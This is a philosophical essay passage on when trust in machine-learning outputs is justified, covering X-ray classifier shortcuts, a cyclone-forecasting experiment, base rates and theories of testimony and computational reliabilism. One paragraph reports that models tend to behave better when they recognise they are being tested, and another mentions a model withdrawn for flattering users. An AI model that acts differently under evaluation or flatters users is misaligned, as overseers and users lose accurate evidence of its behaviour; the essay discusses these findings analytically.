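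On Garson's theory this doesn't matter. If the firm kept the classifier because of its pooled score, everything that raised the score helps explain why it outlasted competing classifiers. Graham's three-clause definition requires a benefit, and if the relevant benefit is better diagnosis, the letter contributed little to it. Someone using that definition could call responding to the letter a by-product of training rather than part of normal functioning.

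Chest drains raise a similar problem, because doctors use them to treat collapsed lungs and they are visible on later X-rays. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier classifier that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was present and 0.770 when it wasn't. They found a much smaller gap for a newer model, MedCLIP, which scored 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, although some of the drain labels were wrong. A classifier that relies on drains does best on patients whose doctors have already found the collapsed lung, so detecting it again helps few of them.

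### The firm's intentions and typical use

If normal conditions are the ones the designer had in mind, Northside's conditions are normal after all, because the firm wanted a classifier for adult chest X-rays from any hospital. The classifier is therefore defective. It is defective at Eastside too, even when it gives the right answer, because the firm didn't want it to respond to letters.

If normal conditions are the typical conditions of use, they depend on who the firm's customers are. If nine in ten of the X-rays that the classifier processes come from hospitals like Northside, it is unreliable in normal conditions. If the firm sells mainly to Eastside and its partners, Northside is abnormal again. A large new contract could therefore change whether the classifier counts as reliable in normal conditions, even if the classifier itself stayed the same. Before the first sale, it would have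 no normal conditions, because there would be no typical use.

The firm's intentions are the best basis for a complaint against the firm, but the historical definition best explains where the classifier will succeed. The historical definition is harder to apply in practice to a classifier than to human vision. We know roughly what conditions made eyesight useful to our ancestors, but a developer may not know that her classifier succeeded because of a letter in the corner of the images. She may have to edit or swap images to discover its normal conditions.

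### How far can accuracy fall?

Let P be the joint distribution of inputs and truths in training, which gives a probability to every combination of, for example, an X-ray and a true diagnosis. Let Q be the corresponding distribution in use. If A is the set of combinations that a fixed classifier gets right, its accuracy is P(A) on new cases from P and Q(A) in use.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of cases:

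TV(P, Q) = max over all sets B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

Since A is one of these sets, it follows that

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

If a classifier correctly classifies 97 per cent of new cases from P, and the distance between P and the distribution of cases in use is 0.05, it must correctly classify at least 92 per cent of cases in use. This holds for any fixed model, whether or not it has a function.

But the guarantee is often useless in practice. The hospital-recognition network correctly identified the source of 99.95 per cent of the NIH X-rays and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. The set of X-rays that it attributes to NIH therefore has a probability of about 0.9995 at NIH and at most 0.0002 at Mount Sinai. This means the distance between the two distributions is at least about 0.999, so accuracy could fall from perfect to almost zero without violating the bound.

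A classifier that Zech and colleagues trained only on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The decline was modest, although AUC isn't the same as accuracy. Most of the differences that let a network identify the hospital must have had little effect on the classifier. The distance between P and Q counts every difference, relevant or not, so we can't use it to determine which new conditions are relevantly similar to the old ones.

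### Why base rates belong to normal conditions

A bound on overall accuracy can also be too reassuring. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of the people who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). A hospital and a clinic each use it on 1,000 people. Pneumonia affects 30 per cent of patients at the hospital and 2 per cent at the clinic.

| | Have pneumonia | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
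|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Clinic | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The test classifies 90 per cent of patients correctly in both places, but its flags are usually right at the hospital and usually wrong at the clinic. If the two places differ only in how common pneumonia is, the total variation distance is 0.28, so the bound allows accuracy to change by 28 percentage points, although it doesn't change.

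This is because a flag multiplies the odds of pneumonia by the same factor everywhere, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds rise from 3:7 to about 3.9:1 at the hospital, and from 1:49 to about 0.18:1 at the clinic. Gaps this large occur in practice. In Zech and colleagues' data, the pneumonia rate was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. At those rates, the same test's flags would be right about 82 per cent of the time at Mount Sinai and 8 per cent in Indiana.

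The prevalence of a disease helps explain why a classifier's flags for it were mostly right in the past, so prevalence is part of the classifier's normal conditions. If prevalence changes, the classifier can be outside those conditions even if every image looks exactly like the ones in its training data.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

X-ray classifiers leave their normal conditions in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment with FourCastNet, a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast for several days.

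The full training data covered the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so Sun and colleagues removed all samples in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. These were roughly the samples with a cyclone of Category 3 or above, and they made up a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made another training set by removing a random quarter of the data but keeping all the strong cyclones. In two further sets, they removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic.

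They trained five models on each of the five sets, starting from different random parameters, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, which they treated as Category 5. The models with the full data and those with the random removals somewhat underestimated how much these cyclones strengthened but still forecast it fairly well, so having less data wasn't in itself the problem.

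The models trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. If a forecast began while a cyclone was still weak, the models predicted that it would strengthen for about a day, until it was nearly as intense as the strongest cyclones in their training data. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the cyclone was already strong when the forecast began, the models predicted that it would weaken.

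The usual measures didn't reveal this weakness. These models were about as accurate as the others on everyday weather and weaker cyclones, and they predicted the paths of the strong cyclones about as well.

Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin harmed the forecasts much less. The models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast strengthening for all 13 test cyclones there, and for three of them they did about as well as the fully trained models. The models trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also forecast strengthening in that basin. In both cases the forecast pressure often fell well below 970 hPa. These models did somewhat worse than the fully trained ones, perhaps because they had fewer strong cyclones to learn from, but they had evidently learned from strong cyclones in other basins.

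The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with very low pressure. These storms didn't help, and Sun and colleagues think this is because different physical processes drive them. Heat from condensing water powers a tropical cyclone, while storms at higher latitudes depend mainly on contrasts between warm and cold air.

The experiment fits the view that conditions are relevantly similar when they share the features that explain past success. For this model, a strong cyclone in another ocean was relevantly similar to the missing ones, while a storm with equally low pressure over the North Sea wouldn't have been. Even experts couldn't be sure of this in advance. Sun and colleagues were somewhat surprised that what the model learned in one ocean carried over to another, because its inputs implicitly contain information about location.

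They tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, though they expect similar models to have the same weakness. Newer models do better on cyclones that are rare but not absent from their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these models with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. One of them, FGN, predicted cyclone positions better than the physics-based system for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025.

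FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The data used for most of its training also understate cyclone winds, and further training on a different dataset didn't remove the bias. These results don't contradict the earlier experiment, since nobody removed strong cyclones from the newer models' training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) still calls it an open question whether models that learn from data can produce events more extreme than any they were trained on.

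### Why good test results may not carry over

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical theory of machine learning, offers guarantees about new cases. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, explains the central one. A learning method chooses a rule from a hypothesis class, which is the set of rules that it can choose from. For some classes, there is a method with the following property. Whatever small margin ε and small probability δ we pick, a large enough training sample ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that

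error rate of the chosen rule ≤ lowest error rate of any rule in the class + ε.

The guarantee assumes that the training cases and the later cases all come independently from the same distribution, though we don't need to know what that distribution is. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Northside, or a cyclone stronger than any in the data.

The guarantee also compares the chosen rule only with other rules in the class. If the best rule available is wrong 40 per cent of the time, a method that finds a rule with an error rate of 41 per cent meets the guarantee for ε = 0.01. Someone who expects a low error rate is assuming that the class contains a good rule, and the guarantee doesn't support that assumption. Sterkenburg accepts that this justification is relative to the choice of class. He also acknowledges that the theory seems unable to explain why deep neural networks do so well on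 new cases.

A test on held-out cases measures the error rate of one finished model directly, so it avoids the second limitation, but it still has the first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that developers' test data often contain the same shortcuts as their training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut passes the test.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on a large public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out questions, it beat the leading models that were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options, which the held-out questions shared. On the historical definition, the model's normal conditions include those questions but not real patients.

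Testing a model at another hospital is a better check, though it will miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both of their collections. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both places, a classifier could do well in both by guessing from sex. Good results would then support relying on the classifier in similar populations, but not the belief that it detects the disease in the lungs.

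Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported this with OpenAI in September 2025, and found that models tend to behave better when they recognise a test. The research concerned misconduct such as deception, so it isn't direct evidence about factual accuracy. But it is a further reason for caution, because a model that works differently in tests and in use can build up a record that applies only to tests. A fixed model can do this only if something in its input differs between the two, so a test that resembled ordinary use closely enough would solve the problem, though it is difficult to know when a test is close enough.

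### How well can current methods detect unfamiliar inputs?

An unfamiliar input can produce an extreme probability, so a probability near one half, the simplest warning sign that a model has left its normal conditions, will not always appear. Suppose a classifier's score rises in proportion to the brightness of a patch in the lung, and a typical bright patch gives a score of 3, which means a probability of 0.95. If a new scanner makes the patch twice as bright, the unfamiliar brightness itself makes the classifier more confident, raising the score to 6 and the probability to 0.998.

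Models are often too confident even on familiar kinds of image. Pedersen and colleagues found some overconfidence in all three classifiers they built on MedCLIP. Lotfinia and colleagues hid the part of each X-ray that a radiologist had marked as abnormal, to see which correct answers depended on it. The systems were no more confident in correct answers that depended on that part than in those that didn't.

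Another method is to train several models and look for disagreement. The cyclone experiment informally tests this. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran each of the five models trained without strong cyclones from 51 slightly different starting points. All 255 forecasts showed the hurricane weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hectopascals within five days. It actually became a Category 5 hurricane. The models had similar gaps in their training, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

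Developers can also check whether new inputs differ from the training data. Networks can be extremely good at telling the two apart when they have examples of both, as the one that recognised hospitals did. But a developer seldom has examples from every hospital that might buy the product, and a classifier may still work well at an unfamiliar hospital. Classifiers that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from NIH or Mount Sinai alone did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the hospital where they were trained, although only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the study could have missed a moderate decline. A detector that flagged every Indiana X-ray would have been of little use to a doctor, even though it was right about where the images came from.

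Some systems that answer in words can flag an unsuitable image, but they don't do so reliably. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat in 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present. Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, declined to answer 86 per cent of them, often because there was no chest in the picture. When the image was random noise, it declined only 45 per cent. A simpler classifier that processes only images classified the finding as present for 84 per cent of the questions with the cat.

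Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, and ordinary software can easily check whether a user has attached a file. But it can less easily check whether an X-ray lacks a marker that nobody knew was important.

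Detecting a change in base rates alone requires looking at many inputs together, because each input may be ordinary on its own. The pneumonia test flags 340 of every 1,000 patients at the hospital but only 116 at the clinic, so a steep fall in the proportion flagged would suggest that conditions had changed.

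## What justifies the user who believes a system's output?

Suppose developers kept a classifier because it reliably recognised animals. It still works as it did then, and Jones's photograph resembles the ones it succeeded on then. Jones reads "mountain goat" on his phone and believes it. On Graham's account, these facts about the classifier are not enough to justify his belief. The belief has even the lowest grade of justification only if Jones's own belief-forming process has the function of reliably forming true beliefs and is functioning normally.

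There are two processes to assess. The classifier turns a grid of numbers into a label, and Jones sees the label, understands it and accepts it. Either process can go well while the other goes badly. Jones might believe a very good classifier only because he was hoping to see a goat, and a careful reader might pick out the true answers from a poor classifier's output.

### Truetemp

The simplest way to give Jones the benefit of the classifier's successes would be to count it as part of his own way of forming beliefs. Graham rules this out in at least some cases by requiring that the believer acquired the process normally. That requirement excludes Lehrer's Truetemp, a man with an implanted temperature device (the "tempucomp"), because the operation didn't give the device a function for him.

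In *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension* (2010), Graham describes a person whose beliefs come from an accidentally reliable process. The beliefs are mostly true, which has some value. But the process has no function, so it can neither fulfil one nor function normally, and those are the two achievements that could justify his beliefs.

If somebody implanted the animal classifier in Jones's head while he slept, and its labels automatically became his beliefs, he would be like Truetemp. The classifier's training may have given it a function for its developers, but not for him.

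Jones's case differs from Truetemp's because his phone gives him the label in words, which he has to read and understand and can refuse to believe. On Graham's account, Jones's justification depends on whether the capacities he uses in accepting the label have the right function. Jones knows no more about how the classifier works than Truetemp knows about the tempucomp, but Graham doesn't attribute Truetemp's lack of justification to this ignorance.

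### Believing what other people tell us

Graham's 2010 paper is about beliefs that come from understanding what people say. When a hearer takes someone to have asserted something, she is disposed to believe it unless something stops her. Small children believe nearly everything they understand, but they soon begin to filter:

- If an adult calls a cup a "dog", a child of 16 months pays the speaker more attention than she would pay someone who named it correctly. A child of 18 months may correct the speaker.
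- Children of three and four are less likely to believe someone who sounds unsure.
- At the same age they begin to favour speakers who have been right before.
- Later they check whether a statement fits with other things they believe.

A filter only has to make the hearer less likely to believe a statement when there is a certain kind of sign against it, and it can do this without conscious reasoning.

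Graham argues that this capacity has the function he needs, starting from a thought experiment by C. A. J. Coady. Coady imagines Martians whose reports about absent things turn out to be false whenever anyone checks. No Martian would have a reason to believe such reports, and Graham adds that speakers would then have no reason to make them, so reporting would disappear. This shows that some reports must be true for people to keep making them, but not that most must be.

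Graham then follows Ruth Millikan in arguing that hearers go on believing what they are told only if they benefit often enough, and that they usually benefit by learning something true. True belief therefore helps explain why people make assertions and why others accept them. Some writers say that the function of language is to build social bonds instead. Graham replies that one thing can have several functions, as the tongue is for both eating and talking, and that people build bonds partly by passing on true information.

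Reliability comes from the filters. Speakers sometimes gain by lying, so a hearer who believed everything would often be deceived. Filters stop her from accepting many falsehoods. They also discourage lying, because a liar who is caught loses the trust of everyone who hears about it. Graham concludes that comprehension with filtering has the function of reliably forming true beliefs, although he allows that comprehension alone may not have this function.

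This last step is less secure than the others. Filters that raised the share of true beliefs from 50 to 70 per cent could persist because they were useful, without making hearers very reliable. Graham also offers empirical support, mainly that lies are hard to sustain among people who know one another. He claims only a modest justification for the resulting beliefs, which other information can defeat and which, even undefeated, may be too weak to justify a belief on balance.

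### Do the filters work on machine text?

Graham's argument concerns human speakers, so any conclusion about machines has to be inferred from his premises. A chatbot's output may not be the right kind of thing to believe in this way. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate. Bell assumes that present AI systems have no mental states, so their output can be at most "pseudotestimony".

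This need not be a problem for Graham, because his subject is the hearer's capacity. He counts a belief as based on comprehension even if the hearer mistook a question for a statement and nobody asserted anything. A reader who takes a chatbot's sentence as an assertion seems to be in a similar position. But something has gone wrong when a person mishears a question, so the comparison doesn't show that the chatbot's reader is in normal conditions.

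Conditions are relevantly similar to past ones if they share the features that explain past success, and these features differ from filter to filter. Checking a statement against other beliefs depends on what the statement says and what the hearer knows. If a chatbot gives Einstein's year of birth as 1979, a reader who knows that he died in 1955 will reject the date, just as she would if a person had given it.

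Children can learn something from how confident a speaker sounds, because people who know usually sound surer than people who are guessing. But a chatbot may state an invented birthday as firmly as a real one. A reader who relies on its tone is then using a cue outside the conditions that normally make it informative.

Track records help us judge people because human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. Someone who writes a good essay can nearly always count the letters in a short word. A reader who judged DeepSeek-V3 by its prose would hardly have expected it to miscount the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". A model's past answers can still be informative, but a reader who generalises from them as she would from a person's may misjudge what the model can do.

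A chatbot also lacks the fear of being caught, which may make a human speaker hesitate over a single false sentence. Its developer does have a reputation to protect, and OpenAI withdrew a model that flattered its users. But this pressure acts on the model as a whole, and only after enough people have noticed a problem.

When someone reads machine text, conditions are therefore normal for some of her filters but not for others. If comprehension with filtering counts as one process, it can still function normally, and her beliefs can have grade one. They are much more likely to be true where she knows enough to notice a mistake. Unfortunately, people often consult chatbots about subjects they know little about, where the filter that carries over best, checking claims against what they already know, is least effective.

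Bell proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier, the way a scientist uses a model, while keeping track of where the two differ. Some other philosophers have revised existing concepts to fit AI or introduced new ones, such as Ori Freiman's "AI-testimony". Bell's method seems better here than a new term, because we need to know which differences affect which filters.

### Burge on computer proof

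Tyler Burge offers another answer, which he developed for mathematics. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Part of the proof was a computer's check of more than 1,800 cases, too long for anyone to go through by hand. Some philosophers concluded that belief in the theorem rests partly on observation, because it depends on evidence that computers are reliable.

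Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma can use it without first testing her memory. She relies on her memory, but none of the steps in her proof is a claim about how good her memory is. Burge thinks she can rely on a computer in the same way, accepting its result without evidence that the computer is reliable, as long as she has no reason to doubt it.

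This extends his view of testimony. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he was among the first to defend a non-reductionist view, on which our basic right to rely on other people's words doesn't reduce to other evidence that they are reliable. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) explains that, on his account, a hearer is entitled by default to rely on her own understanding of what was said and on the rationality of its source. Both entitlements are a priori, meaning their force doesn't come from experience, but experience can defeat them.

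Burge's argument fits Appel and Haken's program well because the program carried out their own reasoning faster, using steps that they had chosen and could explain. But nobody chose the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

It is also unclear why a reader should presume that a language model's statement has a rational source. When a person says something intelligible, we can reasonably presume that she has some grasp of the subject. But the first stage of a language model's training rewards plausible text whether or not it is true, so a false birthday can be as intelligible as a correct one. Someone could reply that the rationality belongs to the people who wrote the training text. This reply works for Einstein's birthday, which many people have written down, but not when the model produces a date that nobody ever gave as the person's birthday.

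The argument works better when a model writes a proof in a formal language and a simple program checks every step. People wrote the checker's rules and understand them, so a reader can rely on the checker much as Appel and Haken relied on their program, no matter how the model found the proof. She still has to make sure the formal statement means what she thinks it does. And most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer that anyone could prove this way.

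On Burge's view, a user needn't show that her source is reliable. But her competence at accepting machine text must be reliable in normal conditions. If it isn't, having no reason for doubt doesn't make up for that.

### Habits of reliance

People also learn to rely on particular systems. Through trial and error, a habit of accepting a system's answers could get its own function of producing true beliefs, just as a child's way of tying his shoes gets its function.

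Graham notes that such learning works only if the learner perceives both what she did and what came of it. If a false answer never causes her any trouble that she notices, its falsehood can't weaken the habit.

Suppose a programmer and an amateur historian each accept 200 answers from a model, and 30 of each person's answers are false. The programmer runs the code she is given and discovers all 30 failures. The historian looks up one answer in ten, so she discovers about three mistakes. The model is right 85 per cent of the time for both, but the historian, who counts the answers she didn't check as correct, thinks it was right about 98.5 per cent of the time.

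If the model had been right only 60 per cent of the time, each person would have received 80 false answers. The programmer would have found all 80 and probably stopped relying on it, but the historian would have found only about eight, so the model would still have seemed right to her 96 per cent of the time. She would probably have kept relying on it, so its accuracy does little to explain why she does. A better explanation is that asking the model is quicker than going to a library.

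A convenient habit can also have a truth function, as the programmer's does even though it also saves time. The useful test is whether the habit would have weakened if many more of the answers had been false. One person's reliance on a chatbot may pass this test for code and fail it for history, so it seems best to treat it as two habits.

Feedback can also mislead. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred replies that took their side. A user who shares that preference, and who treats her own satisfaction with replies as feedback, is learning to rely on agreement.

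A habit that does have a truth function has its own normal conditions. They include whatever made the answers mostly true while the habit was forming, such as the version of the model and the kinds of question the user asked. If a hospital replaces its scanners, both the classifier and the doctor who has learned to rely on it may be outside their normal conditions. If the hospital instead buys a different classifier, the new one may be in its normal conditions while the doctor is outside hers, because she learned when to believe the old one.

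### Spotting unfamiliar questions

A user can be more reliable than the model she uses if she notices when it is likely to fail. Suppose a mechanic asks a model to diagnose engine faults, and a tenth of her questions are about unfamiliar engines. The model is right 98 per cent of the time about familiar engines and 60 per cent of the time about unfamiliar ones. She recognises four in five of the unfamiliar engines as unfamiliar and uses the manual for those instead. She never mistakes a familiar engine for an unfamiliar one.

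| Over 1,000 questions | Answers accepted | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts everything | 1,000 | 942 | 58 | 94.2% |
| She discards 80 unfamiliar cases | 920 | 894 | 26 | about 97.2% |

Her filter removes more than half of the false beliefs even though she can't tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one, because she only has to tell one kind of engine from another. It discards 32 wrong diagnoses, along with 48 correct ones.

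The figures depend on her using the right cue. If she discarded 80 answers because of a cue unrelated to accuracy, such as awkward phrasing, about 94.2 per cent of the rest would be true. A few false alarms matter much less. If she also discarded a fifth of the answers about familiar engines, about 97 per cent of those she kept would be true, but she would have lost 180 answers, nearly all of them correct.

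The filter becomes more valuable as unfamiliar questions become more common. If half of her questions concerned unfamiliar engines, 79 per cent of the model's answers would be true, but with the same filter, about 92 per cent of the answers she accepted would be true.

It can't make every accepted answer equally safe. She still accepts the model's answers in 20 unfamiliar cases, and only 12 of those answers are right. Her method is 97.2 per cent reliable over many questions, but the chance that it has given her a true belief about any one of those 20 engines is 60 per cent.

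On Graham's account, a user's filter on the system's outputs contributes to justification only if it is part of a process with the right function. A mechanic is well placed to acquire such a process. If a diagnosis is wrong, the engine usually still doesn't run properly after the repair, so she can learn which engines the model gets wrong.

### Evidence that conditions have changed

Suppose the mechanic reads in a trade magazine that a manufacturer has put a new engine into a car she has repaired for years. This gives her a reason to think that the model may not work well on this car, which removes or weakens her justification for believing its latest diagnosis, although the magazine doesn't say that the diagnosis is wrong. As with Alice and the red lamp, this is so even if the magazine is mistaken.

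Such evidence matters to the extent that it should lower her confidence. If she learns that an engine is unfamiliar to the model, the chance that the model's diagnosis is right falls from 94.2 to 60 per cent. A notice on every page that the model can make mistakes gives her almost no new information, because she already knows that it gets some engines wrong and the notice isn't specific to this one.

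Failed repairs can also be defeaters. If the model were right about this car 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent, the probability of three wrong diagnoses in a row would be about 8 in a million. If it were right 60 per cent of the time, that would rise to about 6 in 100. After three failures she has strong evidence that something has changed, even if she doesn't know what.

A defeated justification can be restored. In one of Graham's examples, Nick is suspicious of what Oscar tells him and doesn't believe it until he has thought it over and decided that Oscar is reliable. His belief then rests on an argument that has Oscar's statement as one of its premises. The mechanic could do the same if she phoned the manufacturer and learned that the new engine has the same fuel system as the old one.

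The case is harder if the magazine arrived but she never opened it. She has no evidence against the diagnosis, and Graham's clauses for grade one don't mention evidence she ought to have had. Goldman's early requirement might count against her, because reading the magazine was a reliable process available to her and would have stopped her from believing the diagnosis. Holding that against her seems reasonable if mechanics are expected to read their trade notices, but much less so if the news appeared only in a foreign newspaper.

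### Justified, but badly placed to act

Now suppose no notice appeared and the new engine looks exactly like the old one. The mechanic asks the model about the first such car she sees and gets the usual kind of answer. Her habit of relying on the model formed through years of successful repairs. It is functioning normally, and she has no defeater. If her habit has the function that Graham requires, her belief has grade one, like Vicki's beliefs in the vat.

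She isn't to blame for believing the diagnosis, but neither is a new apprentice who accepts the model's answers only because everyone else in the garage does. Her habit, unlike his, has a history of leading to true beliefs. Vicki and Ben the astrologer differ in the same way.

This difference doesn't help her act well on this car. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves her £100 and a wrong one costs her £400 in unnecessary parts. Acting on a diagnosis is worthwhile on average only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. At her usual 94.2 per cent, she gains an average of about £71 per job, but at 60 per cent she loses an average of £100.

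To act well, she needs the model to be reliable in her present circumstances, and grade one doesn't provide that. She can't tell whether it is reliable by examining her own belief, because the belief seems to her no different from the thousands that turned out well. If the model's developers know about the new engine, they can warn her. Otherwise she will probably find out when repairs fail.

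## Could a record of accuracy justify reliance without any appeal to function?

When the mechanic meets the new engine, she most needs to know how often the model is right about engines like it. She could find out by trying the model on a few dozen of them. She wouldn't have to assume anything about what the model is for or how it came to exist, so a simpler theory could base the justification of her beliefs directly on the model's accuracy.

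### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán (2026) defends a theory of this kind, computational reliabilism, in *Beyond Transparency*. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. The system includes the people and practices around the program. It is reliable if it has a propensity to give outputs that are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time across an appropriate range of cases. A good record is evidence of this propensity but isn't the same thing.

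Since nobody can observe a propensity directly, Durán looks for reliability indicators, which are features of how people build, test and use a system that count towards its reliability. He sorts them into three groups:

- **Technical performance** covers how developers collect data, choose a design, handle errors and validate the results. For example, they might compare a program's forecast of a patient's illness with the records of earlier patients. Methods with a history of success count in a system's favour. Poor testing counts against it, as with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses.
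- **Scientific practice** covers the experts' competence and the use of established concepts and theories. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers, proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It drew on known links between diseases, genes and drugs, which gives its proposal more support than a bare correlation would have.
- **Social assessment** covers replication, debate and comparison with what scientists already accept. After the proposal, other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the debate helped to show for whom the drug might be unsafe.

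These indicators support the claim of reliability in different ways. Careful data collection makes a classifier more accurate, whereas a validation study only measures how accurate it is. Durán declines to say whether the indicators have some property that makes a system reliable or are merely means of conferring reliability on it, so it is unclear whether a system could be reliable without them.

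Durán doesn't require transparency, meaning an account of how a program's inner workings led to its output. Nobody can follow all the relevant steps in a large network, and he thinks following them wouldn't be enough anyway. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took to show that it hadn't merely memorised the photographs.

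Inspecting this network might reveal that it relies on the curve of the mouth or the distance between the eyes, but it wouldn't show that either is related to crime. That is a question for people who study crime. The example is good evidence that transparency isn't sufficient. Transparency can still help, since DeGrave and colleagues exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers partly by identifying which parts of an image mattered. Durán can treat such findings as further evidence about reliability without making them a condition of justification.

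The example is also awkward for his definition, because if the network did classify new faces correctly most of the time, it would be reliable in his sense, whatever criminologists thought of it. A better objection is that the network's success on one set of photographs is weak evidence that it would classify other people correctly. Durán doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied collection.

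### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, objected that a few terrible mistakes can disqualify an algorithm as reliable even if they barely affect its success rate. A face-recognition program that places an innocent person at a crime scene might be an example. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that such an error should prompt a search for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. If people begin to wear face masks, for instance, investigators should stop relying on a program built for uncovered faces until the masks come off or the program improves. In another case, the program NarxCare flagged a woman as a likely drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, a possibility that no indicator had covered.

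This is sensible advice about repairing a system, but Humphreys's objection seems to combine the question of whether an output is probably correct with the question of whether to act on it. If a program makes one mistake in 10,000 identifications, each identification is very probably correct. A jury may still refuse to convict on it alone, because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. How serious an error would be affects how sure someone should be before acting, as the price of unnecessary parts did for the mechanic.

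Another difficulty arises when a doctor and a program disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that computational reliabilism can't yet settle such disagreements. A reliabilist could tell the hospital to follow whichever is more reliable, but this requires comparable reliability figures for both on the relevant kind of patient, and an update to the program can make its old figure obsolete.

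*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents a more recent version of the theory, which helps by tying justification to a specific task. On this version, a person is justified in accepting an output for a task if and only if the process is reliable for that task, and its reliability gives her reasons that other information can defeat. A classifier may therefore justify beliefs about whether a tumour is present but not about how fast it is growing.

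### Duede: neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022) agrees in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He argues that their justification must be of a new kind because none of the familiar kinds fits.

Duede rejects the track record of deep learning in general as grounds for reliance, because nobody has counted all the failed attempts. A particular model's record is better, but he thinks it is still not enough. Training can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave differently in use. Real data may also contain so many kinds of rare event that a test misses most of them. Because people can't interpret the models' inner workings, they can't tell which of the models with equal scores will work well in practice.

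Scientists also rely on instruments whose workings they don't understand. Seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction. Duede thinks their reliance could be justified because a regular physical process connected the telescope with what they saw, and careful tests could establish the instrument's limits. But he denies that any such process makes a trained model reliable, since the model is a mathematical function that a computer merely carries out. A simulation is also a calculation, but scientists know which equations it solves and when its methods apply. They know of no such principles for a trained network.

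Expert testimony requires reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody has a proof that others can check. Duede argues that even if a trained model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them. He concludes that justified reliance on deep learning will have to come partly from new methods for experimenting on the models themselves.

This argument is weakest on the track record. Rare events can make the average of a quantity such as financial loss very hard to estimate from a sample, but they have less effect on estimates of the share of right answers, which always lies between 0 and 1. If a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 patients drawn at random from those it treats, the measured share will be within about three percentage points of the true one at least 95 per cent of the time, however unusual the patients are. A test can miss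 most kinds of rare case and still estimate how often the classifier will be right overall.

Duede's worry about equally good models is stronger, because it concerns patients unlike those in the test. Two classifiers with the same score at one hospital may perform very differently at another. So a record of accuracy can justify reliance where the hospital has sampled its own cases, but Duede is right that it can't do so everywhere.

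The contrast with telescopes is also less sharp than he suggests. A tumour affects an X-ray, which affects the numbers the classifier receives and therefore its output. This process is physical throughout, although nobody has a simple law connecting the tumour to the output. Early astronomers didn't have an adequate law for their telescopes either, but they still tested them.

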